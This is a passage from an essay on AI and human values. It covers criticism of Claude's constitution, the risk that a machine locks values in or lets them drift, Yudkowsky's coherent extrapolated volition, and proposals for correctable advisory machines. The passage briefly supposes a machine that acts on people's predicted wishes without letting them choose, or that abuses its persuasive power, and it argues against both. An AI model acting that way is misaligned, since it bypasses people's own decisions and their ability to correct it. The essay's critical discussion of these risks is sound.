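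For now, Anthropic does most of the correcting. Yuval Shany, a law professor quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, complains that Claude's constitution gives little detail about how Anthropic uses it in training or where its further guidelines come from. He also thinks it avoids hard questions, such as what Claude should do if loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with its commitment to helping people find out the truth.

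### Keeping values without freezing them

Suppose people could build a machine that preserved whatever values they gave it. If the citizens of Athens had built one in 400 BC, it would have protected slavery along with drama, friendship and public debate. A machine that instead followed people's values as they changed would have allowed abolition, but also any other gradual drift in values, including drift it had caused.

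Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* in 2004 to escape this dilemma. The machine would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, and would act where those wishes agreed. He explains the idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. If the diamond is in box B, a man who asks for box A because he thinks it holds the diamond really wants box B. In the same way, an Athenian who had heard every argument about slavery, including those made by slaves, might have wanted to abolish it. The calculation starts from people as they are before the machine changes them, so the machine can't succeed by giving them wishes that are easier to satisfy.

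Knowing more about love is much harder to define than knowing more about a box. Somebody who reads the old love letters before the medical statistics may form a different opinion of grief from somebody who reads them in the opposite order. The designers have to choose which kinds of reflection to simulate, which is itself a judgement about values. The extrapolated wishes might also conflict. The grandmother who refused the treatment for grief and the grandson who was glad of it might understand each other perfectly and still want different towns.

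Some researchers take extrapolated volition seriously enough to judge models by it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic and posts as evhub, says that choosing between the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus and that of a median human would be "a pretty close call", and that he would probably pick Claude. He nevertheless remains very worried about future models. Nobody knows how to calculate either volition, so his judgement is an informed impression of the model's character. The main difficulty with the proposal is that people couldn't check the machine's answer either, so they would be trusting it heavily when they could do little to correct it.

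The alternative is for people to keep deciding for themselves, with help from machines that they can correct. If a machine correctly predicts that a town would vote to keep its slow meal rounds, and keeps them without a vote, the residents get what they would have chosen but haven't chosen it. That is a loss to anyone who thinks making one's own choices is among the things worth preserving. People who decide for themselves can also learn from living with the result, which a simulation doesn't involve.

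How well people can keep choosing their values depends on the conditions in which they choose, and rapid change would make those conditions worse. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask what would have happened if the last century had taken ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour limit would have led them to take a much riskier course. MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare this acceleration to technology advancing at its usual speed while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

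They accept that aligned superintelligence could help with many of the decisions but argue that it can't take over all of them. Some will come up before such a system exists. Others, such as agreements to share power, may be possible only while nobody yet knows who will come out ahead. So people can't simply wait for such a system to work out which values to protect.

The two approaches can be partly combined. A machine could tell people what it thinks they would conclude after long reflection, and why, and leave the decision to them. This would give them an argument they could dispute, rather than a treatment that caused them to approve of it. The machine could also warn them when a step would be hard to undo, and help them try it on a small scale first. A very persuasive machine could abuse this role, so people would need advice from several systems that didn't share the same faults, and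 some way of thinking without any of them.

Such a machine would most firmly protect people's ability to change their minds, along with enough of the old ways of living that they could return to them. This would have ruled out the Athenian machine, and it would also rule out putting the treatment for grief in the reservoir. But it isn't neutral, because it would hinder a community that wants to bind its grandchildren to its faith forever. It also costs money, since a town that keeps some slow care homes open in case its residents want them back has to go on paying for them while the town next door does not.
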